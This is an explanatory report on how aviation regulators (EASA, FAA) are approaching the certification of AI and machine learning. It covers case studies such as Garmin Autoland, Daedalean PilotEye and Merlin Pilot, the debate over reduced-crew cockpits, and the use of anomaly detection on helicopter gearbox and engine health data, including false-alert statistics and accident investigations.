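EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft that the agency puts out for comment before changing its rules or specifications. This one responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Act mostly does not apply these requirements to aircraft directly, but Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that future aviation rules must take them into account. EASA is drafting specifications to do this.

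The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 (assistance) and Level 2 (teaming) systems. It is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, published by Avionics and Testing Innovations. Supervised learning uses labelled examples, as in the landing camera's training. Unsupervised learning searches unlabelled data for patterns, such as engine readings that differ from the rest.

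A camera system that detects runways or nearby aircraft fits within these limits. The language-model assistants that Stanford tested fall outside them because EASA postponed rules for generative AI, reinforcement learning, and systems that reason from a stored base of knowledge. Starting with supervised learning is sensible because its testing methods are the most developed, but it leaves the cockpit assistants now attracting the most interest without any proposed rules.

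EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on how dangerous a failure would be and how far people rely on the system. Its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities gives the example of software tools that aviation companies use internally. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it must be qualified if people rely on the output unchecked. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. It would have been worth asking this about Boeing's assumptions of how quickly pilots would correct MCAS.

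Even a final version of NPA 2025-07 would be only half of the framework. EASA also needs a second proposal to write the general requirements into the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design, airline operations and air traffic control. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned to publish this proposal in 2026. In September, AVweb's Ryan found that EASA had not yet published it and still had to respond to comments on the first. Manufacturers can therefore see fairly well what evidence EASA will want, but they can't yet design to a settled rule.

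### What the June 2026 concept paper adds

EASA develops ideas in concept papers before turning them into rules. On 3 June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03, which it describes as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The paper extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (software that draws conclusions from stored facts and logical rules) and Level 3 (advanced automation). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the paper's opening chapters, says the paper also covers language models.

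Developers of a model trained by reinforcement learning have to show that its training scenarios were correct, complete and representative, because there are no labelled images for an auditor to inspect. Their evidence has to cover the simulator as well as the model. A landing controller trained in a simulator whose gusts were too gentle, for example, could have an excellent score and still handle a real crosswind badly.

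At Level 3, EASA proposes two ways to oversee a system that has full authority to act. With remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" monitors the system in place of a person. mefby reports that EASA intends both methods to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

Remote oversight can plausibly meet the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement if the alert comes early enough and the data link works. Delegated oversight is harder to justify, because the Act refers to oversight by natural persons and the overseer is software. EASA has some room for interpretation, since aviation rules only have to take the requirement into account. Like a runtime monitor, the software overseer may also miss failures that the main system doesn't recognise.

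The most important idea for pilots may be "net safety benefit". Safety engineers normally count the harm that a system could do by failing and give it no credit for the accidents it prevents. Suppose that ten mid-air collisions would happen without a traffic detector. The detector prevents four of them but causes another by distracting a pilot, so seven happen. The usual analysis concentrates on the collision that the detector caused. Under EASA's proposal, a demonstrated overall benefit could lower the required assurance level by one step, though never for catastrophic failures and never below a fixed minimum. An EASA board would judge each case.

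If this let a system move from level B to level C, it would matter a great deal, because C is the highest level for which researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance. There is a good argument for allowing it, since people also die when a useful warning system is delayed. But a failure would be just as severe as before, with less evidence that it won't happen, and the benefit is hard to demonstrate before the system is in service.

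EASA suggests "shadow operations" as one source of such evidence. A landing network could calculate the aircraft's position on ordinary flights while the crew lands by other means, and engineers could check its calculations against the actual landing afterwards. This would test the network with real cameras and weather at little risk, but it would not show how pilots behave once they can see the output and start to depend on it.

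### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap sets out principles and future work, but an applicant can't gain approval by complying with it. The FAA calls frozen models "learned" AI and models that keep changing in service "learning" AI. It expects to gain experience with lower-risk uses before moving to more critical ones. It also wants to work within existing approval methods and use industry standards where it can.

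EASA and the FAA largely agree about frozen models and gradual introduction. EASA has written down much more of the evidence it wants, while the FAA leaves more to individual projects and to the industry's standard. The FAA's approach could lead to an early approval if a project goes well, but it gives other developers less guidance for planning.

In June 2026 the FAA and EASA said their leaders would regularly review progress on certification pathways and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). This coordination may help companies that want approval in both the United States and Europe, but it creates no new standard.

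### Whether the industry standard exists yet

ARP6983/ED-324 could give both regulators a common method. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation, are writing it through a joint committee they created in 2019. The document is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software.

The document was still a draft in late October 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page gave a target publication date of 31 December, six months later than the June 2026 target that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) had set in August 2025. The committee has finished two preparatory reports, one on the gaps in current standards and one on terminology.

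After publication, a regulator would still have to accept the standard before an applicant could rely on it. Until then, companies can use the draft in discussions, but they risk the final text or the regulator's view differing from it. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, as is a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

### Garmin Autoland: approval through narrow limits

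Garmin Autoland shows how regulators can approve a very capable function if its use is narrow enough. A passenger can start it with a guarded button if the pilot can no longer fly, and it can also start automatically if, for instance, the cabin loses pressure and the pilot doesn't respond. The system chooses an airport based on factors such as distance, weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. It reports its actions to air traffic control in a synthetic voice, flies an approach by satellite navigation, lowers the wheels, lands, brakes and stops the engine. In May 2020, the Piper M600 became the first aircraft approved with the system.

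Autoland is for emergencies because the alternative is so bad. If the only pilot collapses and no passenger can fly, the aircraft will almost certainly crash, so even a landing system that failed one time in ten would save most of the people aboard. A normal landing system with that record would be intolerable. The rarity of emergencies also helps with the failure targets. If a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and Autoland fails in one such emergency out of 1,000, the combined rate is

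10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Garmin also has to make sure that the system rarely starts by mistake and that a healthy pilot can stop it. Controllers clear other traffic out of the way, which they could not do for every flight.

Wes Ryan of the FAA called emergency use the first step on an "on ramp" towards more regular and more critical use, Aviation Today reported in 2020. He also described Autoland as the closest thing to artificial intelligence in new aircraft systems. That description has confused the discussion ever since, because Autoland is conventional automation that follows written rules with known instruments, and Garmin does not claim that a trained model flies the aircraft. Autoland's approval is good evidence that regulators will let software do a pilot's whole job within tight limits, but no evidence that they will let a trained model control the aircraft.

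Autoland was first used from activation to landing in an actual emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland started automatically. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely.

The pilots had not collapsed, but according to the operator they left the system on because of the mountains, cloud and icing and because they didn't know why the pressure had gone. The operator also said they could not keep part of the system's help and do the rest themselves. The landing is encouraging because it succeeded in difficult conditions. But even a system that failed half the time could easily succeed once, and most of the evidence for Autoland comes from Garmin's tests.

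### PilotEye: closest to approval, and late

Daedalean's PilotEye is the best-documented attempt to get a neural network through civil certification. It uses a camera to detect gliders, birds, parachutes and other traffic, including aircraft that don't transmit their position, and alerts the pilot. It supplements existing traffic equipment and does not steer the aircraft. If the network misses a glider, the pilot is no worse off than without the system, unless they have come to look out of the window less.

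The network is frozen in flight and is updated only during maintenance on the ground. Its performance falls as visibility worsens, so Daedalean has been working on adding infrared cameras. These limits make approval easier, as does aiming for level C, which applies to systems whose failure would be major but not hazardous.

*Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (AIN, June 2025) reported that EASA and FAA officials had made several week-long visits to Daedalean and completed two of four audits. Daedalean expected approval by the end of 2025. In November 2024, AIN had reported that approval was expected by the end of 2024. The first two audits in such a series normally cover planning and development. The third covers verification, where a trained model differs most from ordinary software, so completing two audits doesn't mean that half the difficult work is done.

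*Daedalean PilotEye*, an article by the American aircraft owners' association AOPA, reported in autumn 2025 that two of the four audits were complete and that the third had been due to start that summer. It added that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said that no one had tested the new certification concepts in practice before his company's project. That partly explains the delays, because the regulators are working out their method on the same product they have to judge.

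Destinus (2026), a European defence manufacturer, announced in January that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. It plans to use the technology in products including interceptors and cruise missiles, and says civil work will continue. Destinus calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but names no certificate or regulator. No approval of PilotEye had been publicly announced by autumn 2026, so "certified" is best read as marketing.

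### Merlin Pilot: more authority, less certainty

Merlin Labs is testing a more ambitious system, Merlin Pilot, which flew a Cessna Caravan over Rhode Island in May 2026 with a CNN reporter aboard and a test pilot who kept his hands off the controls. It processed spoken instructions from a mock air traffic controller, replied in a synthetic voice and turned after the test pilot said "Authorize". It then flew the approach and landed in a slight crosswind, according to CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*.

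The demonstration doesn't show how much of the flying depends on machine learning. The language processing clearly does, since no engineer could write rules for every way a controller might phrase an instruction. But AIN reported in 2024 that Merlin and its competitors relied on improvements to existing autopilots and remote piloting. A trained model that processes speech and a conventional autopilot that moves the controls would raise different problems for a regulator. If the controller says "descend to four thousand" and the model outputs "five thousand", an autopilot that works correctly will still level off at the wrong altitude.

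Merlin says it has made hundreds of test flights, but the aircraft in the CNN flight was labelled "experimental" and the company was still seeking FAA certification. In August 2026 New Zealand's regulator gave Merlin a design-organisation certificate. AirPro News' *Merlin Inc Earns New Zealand Part 146 Design Organization Certificate* (2026) says this lets the company approve some designs internally. The certificate shows that the regulator accepts Merlin's people and procedures, but it does not approve Merlin Pilot. The first large-scale use of the system may well be military, because the US Air Force has awarded Merlin a contract worth more than $100 million to bring it to C-130 cargo aircraft.

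### Has any regulator approved a trained model for flight?

As of autumn 2026, there is no public record of a civil regulator approving AI for a safety-critical function in a crewed aircraft. The answer is less clear-cut for other kinds of software and aircraft.

Pilots already use trained models that have no safety role in the aircraft's systems, such as a commercial AI search tool for flight manuals. Many small drones use neural networks to avoid obstacles, but they generally fly under rules that don't require a certified aircraft design. Neither case shows that a regulator has accepted a neural network as safe enough for an airliner.

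Regulators have come closer to allowing AI in collision avoidance. The FAA has a standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, even though a computer produced its table of advice by optimisation, as with ACAS Xu. But the table is finite, and anyone can look up what it advises in a given situation, which is difficult with a neural network.

Some expected "first AI approvals" may involve no AI. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun warning systems as the likely first case, ahead of traffic detection. EASA approved one for Embraer's E2 jets in July 2026, but Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) describes it as an energy-based system that calculates landing performance and does not mention a trained model. That calculation can be done with physics alone if the speed, height and runway data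 are good.

### What a second pilot does

Unlike the systems above, reduced-crew operations would cut the number of pilots, which has made them the most bitterly disputed issue in cockpit automation.

Supporters usually propose starting with extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO. Two pilots would handle take-off, climb, descent and landing, but one would fly the cruise while the other rested. On a 12-hour flight with ten hours of cruise, each might be alone at the controls for about five hours, and the airline could carry two pilots instead of the current three. Single-pilot operations, with one pilot for the whole flight, would come later, possibly with support from the ground.

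The second pilot's most obvious job is to share the work. One pilot flies while the other talks to controllers, runs checklists and deals with the cabin crew or the airline. They also check each other, for example by reading back an altitude the other has selected or asking whether a strange noise was real. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in March 2025, the computer scientist Sami Makaleinen described less visible tasks, such as keeping a colleague calm or helping them stay alert through hours of monitoring. According to Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, he argued that the industry was planning to remove a pilot without accounting for everything pilots do.

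The same article cites Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 carrying 469 people when an engine exploded in 2010. Debris cut hundreds of cables, and the aircraft's computers produced many messages, including advice to pump fuel into damaged tanks. The crew ignored that advice and landed safely. This is strong evidence for human judgement when sensors fail, but weaker evidence for a crew of two, since five pilots were in the cockpit that day.

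The second pilot's other big job is to take over if a colleague becomes ill. In February 2024 the first officer of a Lufthansa A321 lost consciousness on the way to Seville while the captain was out of the cockpit. The autopilot prevented an immediate accident by keeping the aircraft steady for about ten minutes, until the captain got back in and diverted to Madrid.

Aviation medicine relies on that second pilot in its arithmetic. Under the "1% rule", which several authorities have used, an airline pilot may keep flying with a medical condition if the chance of sudden incapacity is no more than 1% a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the hourly risk is about one in a million. The rule then assumes that incapacity is critical for only a tenth of the flight and that the other pilot fails to take over one time in 100:

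10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Without a second pilot, incapacity is critical at any point in the flight. To bring the risk back to one in a billion, an automatic system could fail in no more than one of every 1,000 emergencies. Testers could support that figure with about 3,000 failure-free trials. Autoland suggests that automating the flying itself is achievable.

Knowing when to take over is probably harder. A pilot may be confused by lack of oxygen, or startled, and still be moving the controls. If a monitoring system wrongly classified a healthy pilot as incapacitated once in 10,000 hours, it would make 100 false takeovers for every real one. James Blundell of Cranfield University, who studies startled pilots, told the conference that research on detecting startle from facial temperature, gaze and speech was still at a very early stage.

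### What EASA and NASA found

EASA studied eMCO and reported in June 2025 that a level of safety equivalent to that of today's flights "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The main problems were that a lone pilot could become incapacitated or tired, the loss of cross-checking, and "sleep inertia", the grogginess of a pilot just woken to deal with an emergency. EASA said that new cockpit technology would be needed before such operations could be considered further.

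Pilots' unions welcomed this. EASA says only that nobody has shown eMCO to be equally safe with current cockpits, though some accounts treat its conclusion as proof that one pilot is unsafe. In civil aviation, the lack of proof is enough to stop eMCO, because whoever wants a change must show that it is safe. A cockpit that could reliably detect an unwell pilot might lead to a different result.

NASA's research supports the same conclusion, but its results are more mixed. In a study with the FAA, published in 2017, 18 airline crews flew normal flights and flights with equipment failures in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. The researchers compared flights with a full crew to flights with one pilot absent. Pilots who flew alone had a significantly higher workload and rated their safety and performance significantly lower. Pilots nevertheless dealt with the failures in every crew arrangement.

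Each side can cite part of this study. The pilots coped, but they were in a simulator, where they could expect something to go wrong, and a few dozen flights are too few to detect an accident rate of one in a million. The study also used an ordinary cockpit with no AI assistant, so it measures what a second pilot contributes now but doesn't show how much of that a machine could supply.

NASA also tested crews whose two pilots worked in separate places, as they would if one supported the flight from the ground. The pilots could still manage difficult situations, but they preferred to sit together and sometimes lost track of each other's actions. Pilots who share a cockpit can see each other reach for a switch, but a remote pilot or an AI assistant would need another way to make their actions equally obvious.

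### The makers' case

Companies that sell automation argue first that it will make flying safer. Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. That figure is often cited, and software that prevented some of those errors would be valuable. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford, who worked on the ACAS Xu networks, also thinks AI is a promising way to improve safety, though he says the industry has a long way to go.

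But accident statistics leave out the errors that somebody caught. Suppose one pilot makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes and the other catches 990 of them, leaving ten accidents. Investigators will blame human error for all ten. If a machine replaces the second pilot and catches only 980, there will be 20 accidents. The share of accidents due to human error doesn't show whether replacing the second pilot would lead to more accidents or fewer.

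The safety argument also supports adding software to the cockpit much better than it supports removing a pilot. If the software catches mistakes, two pilots using it should be safer than one pilot using it. The argument is more persuasive for a small aircraft such as the Caravan, which one person may already fly, because the software adds a check where none exists.

The real arguments for a smaller crew are pilot supply and cost. Boeing estimates that airlines will need more than 600,000 new pilots over the next two decades. If training can't keep up, airlines may have to cancel flights or leave some places without service. But Boeing sells aircraft, so it has an interest in a high forecast. Cheaper training and better pay could also ease a shortage, though airlines like these remedies less. The argument may still be right, but regulators can't accept a lower level of safety in exchange for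 cheaper or more available flights.

### What the pilots' bodies want

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents more than 79,000 pilots in the United States and Canada, accepts technology that supports a crew but insists on two well-trained and rested pilots on every airline flight. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international federation IFALPA take the same view. After EASA's study, ECA warned that commercial pressure to cut crews would continue.

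These organisations have an obvious interest, since fewer pilots per flight would mean fewer jobs and less bargaining power for their members. Pilots are also aboard when the system fails, and they know a lot about the unrecorded work that prevents accidents. EASA's own study supports their main objection to eMCO, so the case against it no longer depends on the unions' word.

In their joint position paper, summarised by de Vos (2026) in *AI Must Support, Not Replace*, ECA and IFALPA also say that pilots must always be able to override an AI system and that anyone held responsible for a flight must have matching control over it. They want only trained pilots to assess other pilots' performance, and strict limits on the use of data that crews generate. Most of this is compatible with EASA's plans for Levels 1 and 2, but Level 3 is incompatible because no pilot would make the final decision.

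The demand for explainable systems causes more trouble. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that ECA considers "black box" systems, whose decision-making people can't understand or track, unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly every large neural network, even a well-tested one that only points out gliders to the pilot. EASA's demands are more attainable. It wants brief, timely explanations for pilots and a deeper technical account for engineers and investigators. It also treats the declared operating conditions as a partial substitute for tracing each output to a rule. EASA's position is more practical for systems that give advice, provided the pilot can check the advice independently.

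A disagreement over monitoring pilots could also block reduced crews, even if the technology improves. Detecting that a lone pilot is ill or asleep would probably require monitoring the pilot's eyes, face or heartbeat. ECA and IFALPA want any such monitoring to be voluntary and subject to strict privacy safeguards. An airline could hardly rely on a voluntary system as the main protection for a single-pilot flight, because a pilot who declined monitoring would fly without that protection.

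## Why use machine learning on flight health data on the ground first?

Operators can run a trained model on recordings from aircraft that have already landed, so the model has no control over a flight. Flight health data are recorded measurements of an aircraft's engines, structure and systems that engineers use to find wear and developing faults. On the ground, an analysis can take minutes instead of milliseconds and run on an ordinary server, so the limits of aircraft computers hardly matter. An engineer can investigate an alert before anyone takes the aircraft apart, and a false alert need not disrupt a flight. If mechanics later open the gearbox or engine, they can see whether the model was right.

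Engineers can also correct a model much more easily on the ground. Changing a frozen model aboard an aircraft means going back through approval, whereas a team can retrain one on a server, run it on years of old recordings and compare the results with the previous version. But these advantages depend on people noticing the model's mistakes, which is harder when the model misses a fault because there is no alert to check.

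### One cracked gear, from sensor to workshop

A helicopter's main gearbox carries power from the engines to the rotor and has no backup. Britain requires offshore helicopters to carry a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), a set of sensors around the engines, airframe and drive shafts (Air Accidents Investigation Branch [AAIB], 2009).

In 2002 mechanics removed the main gearbox from a Super Puma helicopter after a warning of metal chips in it. They found a large crack in the bevel pinion, one of the gears that drive the rotor. The helicopter's health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) had recorded the gear's vibration but raised no alert. According to *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012), published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), this type of crack normally releases no debris, and the chip appeared only because a second crack happened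 to break off a fragment. The CAA hired GE Aviation to develop a better analysis using data from Bristow Helicopters' Super Pumas, and the pinion's recordings became a test case for it.

An accelerometer on the gearbox picks up vibration from many gears and bearings at once. To isolate one gear, software cuts the signal into pieces one shaft revolution long and averages them. Vibration that repeats with every turn remains, while random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of revolutions, so averaging 100 revolutions cuts it to a tenth.

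The AAIB notes that the operator usually transfers the data to a ground computer once a day. In the Bristow trials, the data then went every night from Aberdeen to a GE server in Southampton.

Software also reduces the signal to a few numbers called condition indicators. One measures vibration that occurs once per revolution, which can rise if a shaft is out of balance. Another measures vibration from meshing gear teeth, which occurs at 1,000 hertz for a 20-tooth gear turning 50 times a second. A third picks up sharp spikes, which a damaged tooth can cause.

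The simplest way to use an indicator is to set a fixed limit for it, but normal readings vary widely between healthy gearboxes. If the limit is 8 and one gearbox normally reads 2, its reading could triple without raising an alert.

GE's system instead combined several indicators into one score. After removing impossible values and isolated spikes, it compared the readings with a Gaussian mixture, a model that describes normal data as a set of overlapping clusters. For a set of readings x, the model calculates

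p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ), over all clusters k

N is a bell curve in several dimensions, with centre μₖ and spread Cₖ, and πₖ is the cluster's share of the data. A low p(x) means gearboxes seldom vibrate like this. The system converts the result to a probability of anomaly between 0 and 1 and raises an alert at 0.9. A second model for each part measures how far the readings have moved from that gearbox's own running median, so it can detect a rise from 2 to 6 even if 6 is ordinary for other gearboxes.

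*Fault detection in operating helicopter drivetrain components* (2018) also combines indicators into one anomaly score, but its method draws a boundary around the normal data instead of estimating how common each reading is. Both models learn what normal vibration looks like, so neither needs training data from cracked gears.

When GE ran its improved model on the cracked pinion's recordings, the score crossed the alert threshold about 40 hours before the mechanics removed the gearbox. The engineers already knew about the crack, so this is weaker evidence than an alert on a new fault.

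After an alert, an engineer looks at which indicators contributed most and checks for simpler explanations, such as a recent repair or a faulty sensor. If none fits, mechanics inspect the gearbox and may remove it. A workshop then takes it apart, replaces the damaged gear and, ideally, reports the findings to the analysts, who can label the recording for future use.

### Engine temperatures and unusual landings

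Airlines follow a similar process with jet engines. A worn engine burns more fuel for the same thrust, and its exhaust gets hotter. The exhaust temperature also depends on the outside air, the altitude and the thrust setting, so software estimates what a healthy engine would show in the same conditions:

deviation = measured temperature − expected temperature

If the software predicts 870°C and the sensor reads 878°C, the deviation is 8 degrees. If the deviation grows to 20 degrees over 1,000 flights, the cause is probably wear, and the airline can plan a repair. The same increase within three flights suggests a fault in the engine or the sensor. The aircraft's other engine is a useful comparison because it flies through the same air. If both engines' deviations jump together, the problem is more likely to be in the calculation than in either engine.

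Engineers can write the formula for the expected temperature themselves or train a model on past flights. A trained model is most useful for combining temperature with fuel flow, vibration and oil pressure, because small changes in several of them may matter even when no single change does. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* describes airlines using models this way to support technicians, but gives no measured results. In a doctoral thesis, Knight applied anomaly detection to thousands of engine runs from Tornado combat aircraft and stressed the need to check data quality first.

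Airlines also search recordings for signs of unsafe flying, a practice they call flight data monitoring. Conventional software looks for events defined in advance, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute within 1,000 feet of the ground. An approach that is slightly fast, slightly high and a little late with the flaps can stay within every limit and still deserve attention.

An anomaly detector can pick out such an approach without a rule for it. If analysts take 20 measurements every second for the last three minutes, each approach becomes a list of 3,600 numbers, and the model finds the lists that are least like the others. A safety analyst then has to decide whether the unusual approaches were unsafe. London City Airport's steep approach, for example, would stand out in the data of an airline that rarely flies there. More worryingly, if most crews approach a certain runway too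 fast, fast approaches look normal there and the model won't flag them.

### Nine real alerts and a hundred false ones

Suppose an operator analyses 10,000 flights, and the aircraft has a developing fault on ten of them. A detector finds 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy flights.

| | Developing fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| No alert | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |

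The share of alerts that are real is

9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

Most of these alerts are false, as are most cockpit alerts for rare faults, because healthy flights far outnumber faulty ones, here by 999 to 1.

On the ground, 100 false alerts in 10,000 flights may be acceptable. If an engineer needs an hour to dismiss each one, the operator finds nine faults in exchange for 100 hours of extra work. If the same alerts appeared in flight and crews diverted each time, about one flight in 100 would divert unnecessarily. An offshore helicopter crew might have to choose between continuing with a suspect gearbox and landing on the sea. A false alert in the hangar can still be expensive if it grounds the aircraft or leads mechanics to remove a healthy gearbox, and every unnecessary repair risks a reassembly error.

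Analysts can often wait for a second alert, unlike a crew with seconds to act. Suppose a fault lasts for many flights and the operator acts only on alerts from two flights in a row. If errors are independent from flight to flight, the chance of two alerts in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% for a faulty aircraft and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% for a healthy one. That leaves about eight real alerts and one false one, so nearly 90% are real. Compared with acting on the first alert, the operator misses one more fault and finds the others a flight later.

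False alerts often aren't independent, because a loose sensor can cause one after another. The existing HUMS in the British trials missed many sensor problems, so bad data could build up over many flying hours. GE's engineers normally discard the most suspicious 1% or 2% of such a model's training data, but for this fleet they had to discard 8%.

Frequent downloads also give a detector many chances to be wrong. With a false-alert rate of 1% and 200 independent downloads, a healthy gearbox has an 87% chance of at least one false alert. *Applying Machine Learning-Based Diagnostic Functions to Rotorcraft Safety* (Wade and Wilson, 2017) therefore uses two measures for the US Army's helicopters: the share of healthy records that a model classifies correctly and the share of healthy gearboxes that it never flags.

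### What fleets have measured

Bristow first tried GE's system for six months in 2006. The programme had begun with 15 helicopters, and the models covered 35 analyses of gears and shafts on each. The system identified six faults that the existing HUMS had missed. It did not detect damage to a tail rotor hinge bearing, so the engineers added a model that used two shaft indicators, and this model gave clear alerts on the same recordings. A second trial in 2008 used the improved models, and GE's analysts sent Bristow a daily report on the fleet.

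The CAA concluded that the system was effective and practical. The six extra faults are good evidence that it could find problems the older method missed. But GE built the system and prepared the report, and a list of detected faults can't show how many both methods missed.

*Technical Report RDMR-AE-11-01*, a US Army evaluation, compared fixed limits with a statistical method for detecting trends. The researchers checked the alerts against records of removed and repaired parts. They could not confirm whether four of the alerts were correct, so they reported best-case and worst-case results.

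| | Real alerts | False alerts | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 9 | 1 | 27 |
| Trend method, best case | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Trend method, worst case | 33 | 4 | 0 |

Fixed limits caught only a quarter of the known faults, while the adaptive method missed none that the researchers could identify. The four unresolved alerts cannot explain so large a difference. However, maintenance records may be incomplete, so the adaptive method may have missed other faults. The result also supports adaptive statistics in general more than it supports any particular kind of machine learning.

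The most comprehensive government audit is less encouraging, though it reports some successes. *Military Readiness* (2022), from the US Government Accountability Office, examined predictive maintenance, in which mechanics use data to repair or replace parts before they fail. The Army said predictive maintenance had helped to avoid four serious aircraft accidents, and described an Apache helicopter whose sensors detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. The Navy estimated that replacing faulty parts, such as cracked bearings, on its H-1 helicopters had avoided 29 emergency landings.

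The Navy also reported about 80% fewer "physiological episodes", in which problems such as a lack of oxygen impair a pilot's performance, after it introduced a health-assessment tool for its F/A-18 jets in 2019. The audit describes no comparison group, so other changes to the aircraft could explain part of that drop. Estimates of avoided accidents have a similar weakness, because nobody knows how long a part would have lasted if mechanics had left it in place.

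The auditors found that the armed services generally had no specific measures of whether predictive maintenance worked. The services also did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts, 20 years after the Pentagon issued its first policy. One obstacle was a shortage of spare parts. Air Force officials said they had none available for early replacements on the KC-135 tanker. Another obstacle was distrust. In the Navy's first shipboard trial, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some algorithms were wrong. They responded more often after corrections and coaching.

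According to GAO, the services had carried out nine of the audit's 16 recommendations by January 2026. Six of the seven still open were about measuring or monitoring results. The military therefore has fairly good evidence that monitoring catches some real faults, but weak evidence on how many accidents it prevents or how much money it saves.

Makers and airlines report more impressive results. According to Roosevelt, Intelligent Automation Corporation said that its equipment had found failing tail rotor bearings on five Apaches and that taking the parts apart had confirmed the damage. *Improving the Performance of Bearing Fault Detection on a Turbo Shaft Engine*, by Bechhoefer and Kethan, two employees of another maker, describes finding a bearing fault before an engine failed. These cases are believable, but companies have little reason to publicise the faults they missed.

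The audit also repeats one airline's claim that more than 95% of its maintenance prompts are valid. To reach 95% in the example above while still finding nine faults, the detector would have to limit false alerts to about one in 21,000 healthy flights. The airline may have an excellent detector, may pass on only the clearest alerts, or may define "valid" loosely. The figure doesn't show how many faults the airline missed.

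### Two gearboxes that failed without a usable warning

On 1 April 2009, a Super Puma helicopter was returning to Aberdeen from an oil platform when its main gearbox broke up and the rotor separated. All 16 people aboard died. According to the AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011), a crack had split one of the eight planet gears in the gearbox's second stage. Planet gears circle a central gear, which makes their vibration hard to isolate with a sensor on the casing.

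On 25 March, about 36 flying hours before the accident, HUMS alerted maintenance staff to a metal chip, Flight Safety Foundation reported. They found a particle on the magnetic detector but did not recognise it as a sign that the gear was failing. According to AIN (2009), the operator then inspected the detector daily and analysed the HUMS data at each return to base for the next 25 flying hours, and noticed nothing else abnormal.

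The engineers had time to investigate and a physical particle to examine, but they still reached the wrong conclusion. A ring of magnets in the gearbox had also made detection harder by reducing the chance that debris would reach the detector. A better algorithm would not solve that problem, because it can only analyse debris that reaches the detector.

Downloading the data after a flight also means that the crew cannact on it in the air. The HUMS logged chip detections, but it was not designed to show them to the crew during the flight. Investigators later recommended a cockpit warning for this type of helicopter. That would give the crew a chance to land, but it would also expose them to false alerts.

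A second-stage planet gear failed again on 29 April 2016, this time in an Airbus EC225 near Turøy in Norway, and all 13 people aboard died. Norway's accident investigation board (AIBN) found in its *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018) that the cracks had started at a tiny surface pit and spread undetected beneath the surface. They took at most 260 flight hours to develop. AIBN also warned that it might not be possible to design an effective enough warning system for such cracks.

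These accidents show that a normal health-monitoring reading doesn't prove a gearbox is healthy. Even so, the CAA believes that HUMS contributed significantly to a fall in accidents caused by technical failures.

### Too few failures to learn from

The Norwegian accident also showed that the inspections needed to correct the model may not happen. Vertical reported that Airbus Helicopters did not cut open and inspect any of the second-stage planet gears removed from service between the two accidents. Inspectors had scrapped many of them well before the end of their intended life. Cutting some open might have revealed early cracks, which analysts could have compared with the vibration recordings. After the 2009 accident, the CAA had already promised guidance on giving operators detailed reports on the condition of removed parts, so that they could judge how well their monitoring worked.

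Even careful inspections find few serious faults. A later British study of tail rotors had data from only three failures, according to the CAA. Engineers can deliberately damage gears and run them on a test rig, but a rig doesn't reproduce everything that affects vibration in a working helicopter. The same type of fault can also produce different symptoms in different gearboxes.

Wade and Wilson had an unusually large collection, with more than 600 nose gearboxes whose condition the Army knew, but only a little over 40 had faults. Healthy parts normally make up more than 99% of those in service, so a program that always answered "healthy" would be more than 99% accurate and find nothing. To avoid this trap, they use a score called informedness:

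informedness = share of faults found − share of healthy parts wrongly flagged

The program that always outputs "healthy" scores 0%. The detector in the earlier example scores 90% − 1% = 89%, below the 95% that the Army's guidance implies for airworthiness use.

The engineers set aside a fifth of the gearboxes for a final test, which would include about eight faulty ones. Even if a model found all eight, the engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 69% of such faults, because 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05. To conclude with the same confidence that it finds at least 95%, they would need to test it on 59 faults without a miss.

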